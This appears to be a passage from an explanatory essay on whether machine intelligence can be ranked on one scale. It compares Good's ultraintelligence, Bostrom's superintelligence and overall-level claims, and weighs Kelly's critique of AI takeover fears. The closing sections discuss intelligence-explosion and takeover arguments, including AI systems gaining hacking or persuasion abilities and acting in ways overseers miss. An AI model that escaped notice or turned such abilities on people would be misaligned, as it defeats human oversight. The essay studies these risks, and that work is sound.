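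These estimates are rough. The Policy Lab had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and test, and too few for some recent models to estimate them well. It also had to assume, among other things, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. In four of its ten runs, the best models were below the average person on puzzles. The Policy Lab warns that the science result mostly reflects breadth of recall. But the main finding, that how models compare with people differs from one ability to another, doesn't depend on the exact estimates.

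Alexander thinks the correlations do extend across species and machines. Humans beat chimps, cows and fish at both parts of the SAT, and GPT-4 beats GPT-2 at both. He is right about these pairs, but in each of them one side is better at all, or nearly all, of the abilities he lists, so they don't help with pairs whose strengths differ. He accepts that future machines may not beat people in every way, but says they could still be smarter in enough ways for a comparison to humans and chimps to seem apt. A cluster rule has to specify how many ways are enough.

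### Three ways to be more intelligent than humans

People who say that a machine is, or will be, more intelligent than humans may mean quite different things. The most demanding version comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel).

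Good's claim doesn't depend on how we weight intellectual activities, because a machine that is better than everyone at all of them ranks above every person under any weighting. The word "far" means that the machine must lead by a wide margin in each activity, which doesn't require comparing one activity with another. We do have to decide what counts as an intellectual activity, though a doubtful case such as catching a ball matters only if the machine does badly at it.

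The standard is much higher than it may sound. Suppose the best people score (9, 2), (2, 9) and (5, 5) on two activities. A machine that scores (8, 8) has a higher average than any of them but isn't ultraintelligent, because the first person beats it at one activity and the second at the other. To qualify, it would have to score more than 9 on both.

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms people in "virtually all domains of interest", as quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel. Applying this definition doesn't require weights either, but it does require a list of domains and a rule about which exceptions to allow and how many.

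Whether a machine counts as superintelligent can depend on how we list the domains. Suppose a machine far exceeds people in 19 domains out of 20 and fails only at manual skill. Most people would accept 95 per cent as virtually all. If we replace manual skill with cooking, surgery, carpentry, sewing and dressing a toddler, the same machine succeeds in 19 domains out of 24, or 79 per cent. We might also refuse to allow some exceptions at all. A machine that exceeded people at everything except learning would fail in only one domain, but it would be strange to call it superintelligent.

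The third claim is that a machine has a higher overall level of intelligence, even if people remain better at many things. Only this claim needs weights and a rule for combining scores, so it is the most vulnerable of the three to the argument from many goals.

| Claim | What it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Better than every person at every intellectual activity (Good) | A comparison on each activity | One person who does better at one activity |
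| Far better in virtually all domains (Bostrom) | A list of domains and a rule for exceptions | More exceptions, or worse ones, than the rule allows |
| Higher overall level | Weights and a rule for combining scores | A lower total under the stated weights |

A statistical index still weights the tests it combines, though the weights can be harder to see. Epoch AI estimates each test's difficulty from the results instead of setting it by hand, and its index treats success on harder tests as more informative. But the score still depends on which tests are included, and Epoch AI says a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

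To say *how much* more intelligent one machine is than another, we also need a scale with equal units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure has them. A rise in IQ from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130, and a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index may not mean the same increase everywhere on the index. We can therefore rank one model above another without being able to say that it is twice as intelligent.

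### Whether arguments about risk need the scale

Some critics think fears of superhuman AI make no sense if intelligence has no single scale. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argued in 2017 on his site *The Technium* that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. This is the first of five claims he made against the assumptions behind the idea of an AI takeover. If those assumptions have no basis in evidence, he said, the idea is closer to a religious belief. The essay *Superintelligence is a free lunch* praises his article as a serious argument that people have exaggerated the risk. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* found Kelly's article unconvincing and said superhuman machine intelligence will probably arrive eventually.

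Kelly's conclusion is too strong. "Smarter than humans" has a clear meaning in Good's sense however many dimensions intelligence has, just as one person can be both taller and heavier than another without a scale that combines height and weight. The phrase is unclear only when the machine is better at some things and worse at others and the speaker doesn't say which abilities they are comparing.

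An argument about risk can also do without the phrase. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". This reasoning relies only on the machine's ability to design other machines. A machine that was excellent at designing AI systems but bad at poetry could start the same process, provided that its successors were even better designers. Similarly, a bank worried about theft needs to know whether a program can break into its computers, not how intelligent the program is overall.

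Alexander illustrates the idea with a deliberately ordinary example, a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger, even though "strength" is a loose word for many abilities. He says the example shows only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen. It doesn't show, for instance, that there is always another box of steroids to open.

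Some arguments rely on a scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it is a quantity. A forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting the growth of something measurable, such as the length of the tasks a system can finish. An argument that infers "able to outwit us at anything" from "far more intelligent than us" is harder to defend. The inference is nearly true by definition in Good's sense of the words, but it doesn't follow if they mean a higher overall level, because a system with a very high total could still be poor at persuading people or at planning in secret.

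Rejecting a single scale of intelligence doesn't make AI safer. On the linear model, machines would have to pass through a stage at which they are about as capable as we are, and people could treat that stage as an alarm. Schneider, who rejects this model, warns that if machines become superhuman at some things while still failing at others, a machine with dangerous abilities may exist before anyone sees one that seems like our equal. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily we can miss what it is doing.

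These arguments therefore depend more on how closely abilities rise together than on whether one number can sum them up. In Epoch AI's deep world, a company that set out to build a model better at programming would also get one better at hacking and persuasion, whether it wanted that or not. In the contingent world, the model would gain mainly the abilities the company was aiming for, and the company could leave some of the dangerous ones undeveloped.
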